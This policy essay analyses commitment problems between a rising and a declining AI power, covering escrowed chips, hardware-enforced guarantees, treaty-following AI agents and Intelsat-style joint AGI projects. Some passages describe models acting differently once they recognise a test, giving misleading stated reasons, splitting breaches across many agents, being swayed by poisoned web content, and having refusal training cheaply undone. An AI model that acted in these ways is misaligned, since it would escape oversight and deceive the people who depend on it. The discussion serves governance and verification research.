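A fine that would hurt B today may be trivial once AI has made B many times richer. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. B's intentions may change too, which they call the type-shift problem.

B could try to reassure A by accepting some cost, and Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When B pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass B's leaders |
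| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on training AI to respect other states' sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to keep funding that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but B recovers it by keeping the promise | Assets that an outsider holds and B can forfeit |

Suppose an aggressive B would gain 100 by dominating A, while a restrained B would gain nothing from it. A will attack first unless B reassures it, and each side would lose 20 in an attack. A restrained B would sacrifice up to 20, with no way to recover it, to avoid the attack. An aggressive B would sacrifice up to 120, because avoiding the attack also preserves its chance to gain 100. It would therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained B was willing to make, whether all at once or in instalments, and A would learn nothing.

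B can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. A restrained B would never incur the penalty, and a penalty above 100 would deter even an aggressive B. A could then rely on the promise even though it still couldn't tell which kind of B it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gains from it. Other states can't do much to a country that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes, but the wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

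In the same example, suppose A would lose 100 if B dominated it. A would then attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that a restrained B would turn aggressive and break its word. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive B would also deter a B that turned aggressive later, so a change of government is mainly a problem for signals that reveal only what the present leaders want. But the size of the penalty needed depends on how much a future leader would value domination, which nobody knows.

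### Deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. B could place assets in escrow, where an independent third party holds them, and would lose them if it broke the agreement.

Powell's example gives a rough idea of how large the deposit must be. After its rise, B could get 6.4 by fighting but only 4.5 by keeping its promise, so the deposit has to be worth more than 1.9, or nearly two years of everything the shared AI produces. If B became certain to win without damage, the deposit would have to exceed 5.5. If AI also made the yearly benefits ten times larger, the required deposit would grow tenfold too.

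Returning the deposit on a fixed date gives B a reason to wait for that date and then break the deal. To avoid this, Patell and Guest propose that B deposit something it can use without getting it back. B could house many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. The host would count the chips, guard the building, and seize or destroy the chips if B broke its promise.

B might try to take the chips back by force. It would have to attack the host and A at the same moment, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on A. If the host had only an even chance of acting in time, the deposit would have to be twice as large. Chips also become obsolete, so B would have to keep replacing them. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow with B's economy, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But artefacts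 seem unlikely to deter a state that wants to dominate the world.

If A hosted the chips, B would worry that A might invent a violation to keep them. An automatic penalty would remove the host's discretion. For example, a switch could cut the power to B's military data centres when sensors detected that B had struck first. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious violation and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. That procedure left time for argument, whereas a switch that acted at once could disarm B because of a faulty sensor or a signal that A had forged. Delaying the switch until a vote might give B time to disable it.

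### Rules built into the chips

A deposit makes breaking the deal expensive, but B could still do it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes breaking the deal impossible. Limits built into AI chips are one candidate, and they would also help with a basic inspection problem. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical trace, unlike uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure.

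*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed design. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that monitors all data going in and out of the chip. The second processor could sign a statement such as "this model used less than the agreed amount of computing" without revealing how the model works. It could also block computations that broke an agreed rule. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip.

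*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the enclosure only needs to show visible signs of tampering if the parties just want to verify what the chips have done. If they want to guarantee what the chips will do, the device must disable itself before an attacker can bypass the rule.

B could not rewrite the rules alone if every change needed the signatures of all the main parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each version of the rules should last about three months, after which the chips would stop working unless their owners installed a new version. A majority could extend the existing rules if the parties disagreed about changing them. But when A and B are the only signatories, a majority means both of them, so either could shut down all the chips by refusing to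 sign. To prevent this, they would need a third signatory or a different rule for renewals.

The most useful application for A may be what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. B's model would run on A's chips in encrypted form, so that A could use it privately but couldn't copy or alter it, and B couldn't take it away. This would increase what A could get on its own, without revealing B's methods to A. But the model would become outdated, and A couldn't retrain it.

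A would also have to trust the devices. If neither side trusted the other's factories, each could make one of the two processors in every device, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. The same test would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a single doctored device, and one may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

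Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips. If A catches B cheating under a verification agreement, A can stop complying at once. If chips enforce the rules, B might secretly bypass them while A's chips are still restricted, and A would lose time unlocking its chips.

This reasoning suits rivals of similar strength. In Aarne and Petrie's model, winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and the first side to defect has a 75% chance of winning. Defection is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying, and a 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both sides from defecting. But a stronger B might have a 95% chance of winning and value victory at three times the present balance. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, the risk of catastrophe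 would have to reach about 65% before B preferred to stay. A's freedom to retaliate would then protect it very little, so a declining party has more reason to want binding rules than the model suggests.

### Weapons that can only defend

Patell and Guest also consider the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of active shields, weapons with built-in limits on attacking. Such a weapon might fire only after an enemy had attacked. A would need to inspect the weapons, make sure that B couldn't remove the limits, and look for replacement weapons that lacked them. The shields would also have to make up most of B's arsenal, since B could otherwise attack with the rest.

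The hardest part is determining who attacked first. B might feed its own weapons false evidence of an attack, and A might conceal a real attack. A geographical limit is simpler because the weapon only has to detect its own location. A missile that disabled itself on entering A's airspace would reassure A considerably, though it wouldn't rule out every kind of attack.

Shields would do little to protect a partner's share of an AI, because B could take over the system without firing a weapon. B might also use the system to invent weapons that no existing limit covered.

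### An AI that refuses the order

B could instead train its AI not to help break the agreement. A modest step would be to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) goes further and proposes agents that carry out a government's orders unless doing so would breach a particular treaty.

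Suppose the treaty guarantees A 55% of the shared system's computing time, and one of B's officials tells an agent to give B all of it for a month. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate how likely the order was to breach them. If that likelihood exceeded an agreed limit, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

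The proposal deals directly with the commitment problem, because an AI that kept sharing the benefits whatever B's next government wanted would make B's promise more credible. A would then need fewer intrusive inspections. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would remove that check, and treaty-following agents would partly restore it.

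AI may also be good enough at law. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, and the arguments received average to superior scores. The judges found them clear and well organised but weaker on legal substance.

Reliability is a bigger concern than legal skill. Agents may favour the interpretation their user wants, and B's official might describe the month of extra computing as essential maintenance. Some models behave well when they recognise a test and differently afterwards. The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that led to its answer. B could also split a breach among many agents, each of which judged its own part legal.

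B could also corrupt the evidence an agent relies on by flooding the internet with its own reading of the treaty. In 2025, researchers found a pro-Russian network similarly publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest limiting agents to authenticated records and letting a human tribunal settle disputed meanings.

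They judged the agents of 2025 too brittle for direct use. Agents have since become much more capable, but that also makes them better at finding loopholes for the governments they serve.

B may be able to get around even a perfectly reliable refusal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user could shut down an agent that was about to honour a commitment. B could also give the refused order to its soldiers, engineers or another AI. Refusal therefore protects A best where B needs that particular system to carry out the order.

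### Checking which model is running

A needs to know that B is running the AI that A approved. Inspectors could compare the running model's weights with an approved copy, and measure electricity use to detect work missing from the logs. They would have to keep checking, because someone with access to the weights can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse. A locked chip that runs only the approved version would help.

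B might also own chips that A doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find them, including suppliers' records, infrared satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites. A data centre that was underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with these methods if its operators kept strict secrecy. But Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would find it hard to conceal large sites from their rivals.

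Several safeguards have to work at once. Suppose A is 90% confident that nobody has tampered with the chips, 90% confident that B has no large hidden data centre and 90% confident that the approved model is the one running. If these are independent, A is only about 73% confident in all three. By the earlier calculation for outside guarantees, A needs 69% confidence if it has kept some chips and staff of its own, and 80% if it would have to fight for whatever it could get, so 73% is enough only in the first case.

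### Successors without the constraint

B will eventually replace the approved model, probably with that model's help. Patell and Guest suggest that a model could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same constraint. Each successor would also have to inherit this refusal.

Suppose B trains one new model a year. A receives its 55% as long as each model inherits the constraint, and once a model lacks the constraint, it never returns. If A gets only 0.16 a year after that, each new model must inherit the constraint with a probability of at least 97.6% for A to prefer this arrangement to fighting now. With four new models a year, the required probability is 99.4%. If A could instead get 0.40 a year on its own, 90% would be enough with yearly models. In this example, a good fallback therefore helps A more than a small improvement in training.

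Patell and Guest warn that a constraint surviving every generation of models would also be dangerous. Many researchers think people must be able to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, and this mechanism would deliberately make that harder. If the first model misunderstood the treaty, its successors might keep its mistaken reading and resist correction.

### AI as an enforcer

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. For example, two countries might build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement. If A and B gave it control of their data centres, it could cut off whichever side cheated. It might also inspect secrets that neither would show the other, because an AI could commit to erasing private information after using it (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

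Such an enforcer would have no career to protect and couldn't take a bribe in the usual sense. But A and B would both have to trust the people who trained it and the place where it ran. If it ran only in B's building, B could switch it off. If it ran in both sides' buildings, it would have to be hard for either side to stop, and then neither could easily correct it after a false accusation.

The power to commit can also harm the people who have it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes countries committing themselves to retaliate against an attack even when retaliation would hurt them too. That might deter an attacker, but nobody could stop the automated retaliation after a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns of extortion. At present, B can refuse some of A's demands because nobody would believe its promise to comply. Once B can make any promise credible,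 A can demand much more, so Patell and Guest want research on commitment tools that work only for reasonable demands.

Lasting commitments would also preserve any mistake in the original terms. Allowing changes that both principals sign would be much safer than allowing none, but a party that profits from a mistake can refuse to sign the correction. It is probably better to make a narrow promise permanent, such as a ban on using the AI to attack the other principal, than a detailed division of benefits.

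### Whether the tools could arrive in time

Patell and Guest, citing the designers, say that chips with flexible guarantees might still need "several years" of development. Petrie and colleagues add that early versions may have to compromise on security. If that estimate means three to five years from April 2025, the chips would arrive between 2028 and 2030. Inspectors would also have to keep track of the many older chips still in use without the guarantees. In the earlier example, B needed only one year to become too strong for A to resist.

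Some weaker measures could start much sooner. B could place existing chips in another country, publish its model specification and let inspectors into known data centres. Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. The protection might only need to last until A caught up or the two sides agreed on something better.

A's uncertainty also helps prevent an attack. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that B would get it if so, and a 50% chance that B would then use it against A. The chance of all three is 12.5%, below the 20% at which A attacked in the first example. If A became sure of the first two, the chance would rise to 50%, and B would need far stronger measures to bring it back down. Weak measures are therefore most useful early, while A still has doubts.

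The party losing power has the most bargaining power early. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to offer what they call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise not to threaten others' security while it keeps its lead. They think a lagging state may prefer to use its remaining leverage to demand a guarantee that the balance of power won't change much. If it accepts the narrower promise, it may be far behind by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon that the promise doesn't cover.

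Before relying on any of these tools, A and B could each spend some months trying to break them. This would expose some faults, but passing the tests would only show that the tools can withstand the engineers and AI systems of the time. B might later use newer models to find a flaw in the enclosure or the treaty text that nobody could have found at signing. A should therefore be slow to give up its own chips and staff in exchange for a technical guarantee, even one that does well in those tests.

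## Stakes, vetoes and expiry dates in joint AI projects

Even with deposits, locked chips and AI systems that refuse orders, the charter of a joint project has to settle who holds the keys, who may change the rules, and for how long. One of the few precedents is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own and run satellites that carried telephone calls and television between countries. The United States began with a clear majority of the votes and gave it up within nine years, and the organisation survived.

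### How the United States gave up its majority

The American member of Intelsat was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962. COMSAT took on 61% of the costs, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Under the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs, so COMSAT could pass or block any ordinary decision alone. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these decisions, that requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock, slightly more than Britain's share.

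When new members joined, each existing member's share shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could take at most 17% in total. COMSAT's share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61% × 0.83), still a majority.

The members also agreed to replace these terms with permanent ones, which they aimed to have in force by January 1970. According to COMSAT (1978), the conference on the new terms opened in February 1969, but the terms took effect only in February 1973, three years late. The delay did little harm because the old terms stayed in force until then. Meanwhile, the satellites reached global coverage and carried broadcasts of the first moon landing.

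The permanent terms, in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), greatly reduced COMSAT's control.

| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets a member's share | A quota, 61% for COMSAT | How much it uses the satellites |
| Most votes one member can cast | Its whole quota | 40% |
| Whether COMSAT can block a major decision | Yes, alone | Only with three other board members |
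| Who manages the satellites | COMSAT | COMSAT for six years, then Intelsat's own executive |

In Seavey's (1985) *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, Washburn, the chief American negotiator, explained the change. COMSAT still had over half of the ownership and use when the talks began, but it expected other countries' use to grow faster than its own, which would have shrunk its share anyway. Most of the nearly eighty member countries wanted an international organisation, not an American one. The talks still took 27 months, and the breakthrough was a package of compromises from Japan and Australia. Washburn thought that COMSAT's chairman, James McCormack, saw the result as a loss.

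Washburn was describing his own success fourteen years later, so his account may make the outcome look more natural than it was. But the agreements themselves suggest two other reasons why the United States could give way. It lost votes but did not become weaker in any way that threatened it, and it kept its most sensitive technology out of the bargain. Intelsat's contractors had to share their inventions with all the members, except those to do with rockets and launches, and the permanent agreement did not cover separate satellites that a country used only for national security.

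COMSAT also needed its partners, because an international call needs a connection in both countries. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) explains that each country decides who may provide satellite services within its borders. If other governments had refused to connect, COMSAT's satellites could have served far fewer people.

Neither reason carries over easily to a shared AI. A principal with the model, the chips and the engineers can run the AI alone. It would also be hard to keep the dangerous part out of the bargain, because the same system may write software, plan military operations and help build its successor.

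Intelsat's later history is less reassuring for weaker members. The Americans had wanted a single global system, but they gave in to Europe's demand for the right to launch regional satellites. Members planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat, but its findings were only recommendations. In 1984 the United States used this freedom to let American companies compete with Intelsat. To protect Intelsat, it at first barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, but it lifted the restrictions in stages. The other members could object but had no way to impose sanctions.

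### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI, though Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the chip industry depends on them. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it without permission.

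The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Changing the AI's basic goals, deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Four of the nine founders could therefore block such a decision, even if together they held only 7% or 8% of the equity.

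But Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the second test and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies and individuals bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5%. Unless the total also included shares without votes, the United States could change the AI's goals alone. It could also change the treaty, since amendments need the same two-thirds majority. A founder that wanted to protect its veto would have to make sure that the final treaty included the second test.

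At the start, the project would strengthen all the founders, because the United States would gain money and secure chip supplies and the others would gain a say in American AI. Power would probably shift towards the United States as the models improved. Half of the computing would be in the United States, and Forethought suggests hiring Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other members would meanwhile have given up training rival models, so they would have less to fall back on. Forethought also wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which could make the shift happen sooner.

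Forethought gives the weaker founders two safeguards against an American takeover. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. The encryption would protect a stored copy well, but the model has to be decrypted while it is running on the chips. The engineers who trained it would also know how to train another.

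Control over chips also gives the founders leverage. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines, for example, or Japan could withhold other equipment. Such threats are most useful before the project has bought its chips, since installed chips would keep working. Forethought therefore suggests that the other democracies form a coalition first and bargain with the United States together.

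### When the project governs everyone

The stakes are much higher in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), where the project's board would have the final say over how its AI behaved. If that AI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its board would in effect govern the world. Forethought claims only that this is likely enough to affect how the project should work.

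One reason to fix each country's votes in advance is that, if votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed votes could come to look very unfair as populations changed, and a country that had outgrown its share would have reason to challenge the rules. In Fearon's model of bargaining over control, a small concession is most dangerous in this situation.

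Outsiders would have even more to fear. If an American project were pulling ahead, other countries might threaten to cut off essential equipment unless they got a copy of the model. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would remove that threat. Under Forethought's proposal, outsiders that followed the rules would get some equity, access to certain models, and a promise that AI would not be used against their sovereignty. The equity could start paying out early, but the promise matters most after the project has won, when outsiders would have the least power to enforce it.

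### Owning a share without control

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. This would be quicker to set up than an intergovernmental project and closer to the present arrangement. In the version with a single American company, any one country might be able to own up to 20% of it.

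Profits and votes could be allocated separately. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote and a class C share has 1,000. Suppose there are 900,000 class A shares and 1,000 class C shares. The class C owners would receive about 0.1% of the profits and cast about 53% of the votes. A foreign government could own a fifth of the company and have almost no say in what the company's AI did.

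The host government would gain the most power. It could regulate the company, block its products, and stop it from selling its best AI abroad. It could also take more of the profits without changing anyone's shareholding. If A owns 20% of a company with profits of 100, and the host taxes profits at 20%, A receives 16. If the host later raises the tax to 70%, A receives 6.

Bostrom suggests several protections against this danger. The host could promise in laws and treaties not to seize the company or tax it punitively. The company could put data centres and copies of the model abroad. Several countries could hold digital keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of them sent regular approval. With nine countries and four approvals required, the data centres would stop only if at least six countries withheld approval.

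Bostrom relies most on self-interest. If powerful Americans own shares too, a government that robs foreign investors also robs those Americans. That seems a good defence against ordinary greed, but it is weaker if officials think that control of the company will decide who dominates the world, or if they can compensate American shareholders and leave the foreigners with nothing. Bostrom also points out that an AI company with enormous profits and few employees would be a tempting political target.

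Shares might not end the race either. Bostrom expects that countries such as China might keep their own AI projects even if they trusted the United States to respect their investments, because they would not want to depend on American technology. Shares might make those projects less urgent. Bostrom intends the scheme mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and leaves what comes after to be decided later.

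### What each tool is worth to the declining party

We can compare a veto with an economic stake using the earlier example, in which A and B share an AI worth 100 a year and A starts with 55. After B becomes more powerful, B could get 60 alone and A only 10, so B can leave A with about 15.

Suppose A has a veto over the AI's goals and refuses to change the original split. B would rather leave, because the split gives it 45 and it could get 60 alone. The veto is still valuable, but it can't preserve the original deal, because A has to give B at least 60 to keep it in the project and can keep no more than 40.

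If A can also stop B from copying the model, B could get only 40 alone. B then prefers its original 45 to leaving, and A can keep its 55. A veto over copying may therefore protect A's goal weight better than a veto over the goals themselves, but only if B can't easily train a replacement.

An economic stake doesn't require A to influence the AI. If A owns a fifth of the project and output stays at 100, A receives 20. If output grows to 400, A receives 80, more than it had at the start, even though B now makes all the decisions. This could easily satisfy a company, but a government that fears for its independence would find it less comforting, because the same growth could pay for B's army. The stake's value also depends on B being willing to keep paying, or on a court being able to force B to pay.

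A has reason to want both a veto and a stake, because they fail in different circumstances. The veto helps most while B still needs A's consent, and the stake helps most if B no longer needs A but still respects property. Neither gives A much protection if B has a decisive strategic advantage and is willing to use it.

Unlike stakes and vetoes, expiry dates can help either side. In Intelsat, the countries whose use was growing wanted new terms, and the party with the majority had reason to delay. With a shared AI, B would normally gain from reopening the agreement once it had grown stronger. A would want either to hold the talks early, while B still needed its help, or to keep its protections beyond the expiry date.

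### An expiry date that shifts power by itself

Suppose the shared data centres can't run without a key that A holds. While the key works, B's chance of winning a conflict is 0.4. The agreement ends in a year, and the key will stop working at the same time. B's chance will then rise to 0.8, even if nobody's AI has improved.

This is the same jump that made A fight in Powell's example, so A has reason to use the key before it expires. B can anticipate this and has reason to disable the key first. The parties chose an expiry date for flexibility, but it gives both of them a reason to start a conflict before that date.

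The danger is greatest when all protections expire at once. If A's protections expired in two equal stages a year apart, A would have just enough reason to accept, as it did when B's rise took two years instead of one.

Intelsat avoided a deadline by keeping the old terms in force until the members agreed on new ones. Such a rule protects A if the old terms favour it and B respects them, but it also lets whoever benefits from the old terms stall. COMSAT could have kept its majority for much longer by stalling. B might eventually leave a project if the terms don't change to reflect its new strength.

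As a compromise, the division of benefits could expire while A kept its keys and its right to a current copy of the model. B could then ask for a larger share, but it could not use the expiry date to lock A out. B would have to accept that A could still stop the project if the talks failed, so the parties might need to require several keyholders to agree before a shutdown.

Forethought would replace its interim terms no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. This is sensible because people know very little about how to govern a world with superintelligence and may design better institutions with its help. But the timing is very bad for the weaker members, because the United States could enter the talks with far more power than it had when the others signed. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would double more than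 sixteen times in five years.

The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree by the deadline. If the interim terms lapsed, the shutdown switches and the division of the model might lapse with them. If the terms continued, the United States would keep its majority for as long as it liked. The weaker founders would probably do better to hold a first review well before AGI and write their safeguards into a part of the treaty that does not expire.

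Members could also disagree about when the five years begin. Forethought would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. Members that wanted to keep the interim terms would have reason to argue for a later date than those that wanted to replace them. A fixed calendar date would avoid that dispute, but it might fall in the middle of a breakthrough.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

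These designs are far from current policy. In June 2025 Bostrom knew of no leading AGI project run by a government or an international organisation. The 2026 talks between the United States and China were about managing the dangers of separate projects.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be, and that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

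US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

Either government could easily reinterpret an unwritten promise, and the public accounts describe no inspections or penalties that would deter them from breaking it. The incident channel may be more useful in the near term, since it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. That would reduce the problem of private information, but it would not reassure a country that expected to fall far behind because of its rival's AI.

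A seat in a joint project might not reassure China either. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founding member, so China could only join later and buy some of the 23% on sale. Even if China bought all 23%, it would be well short of the third of the votes needed to block a change to the AI's goals.
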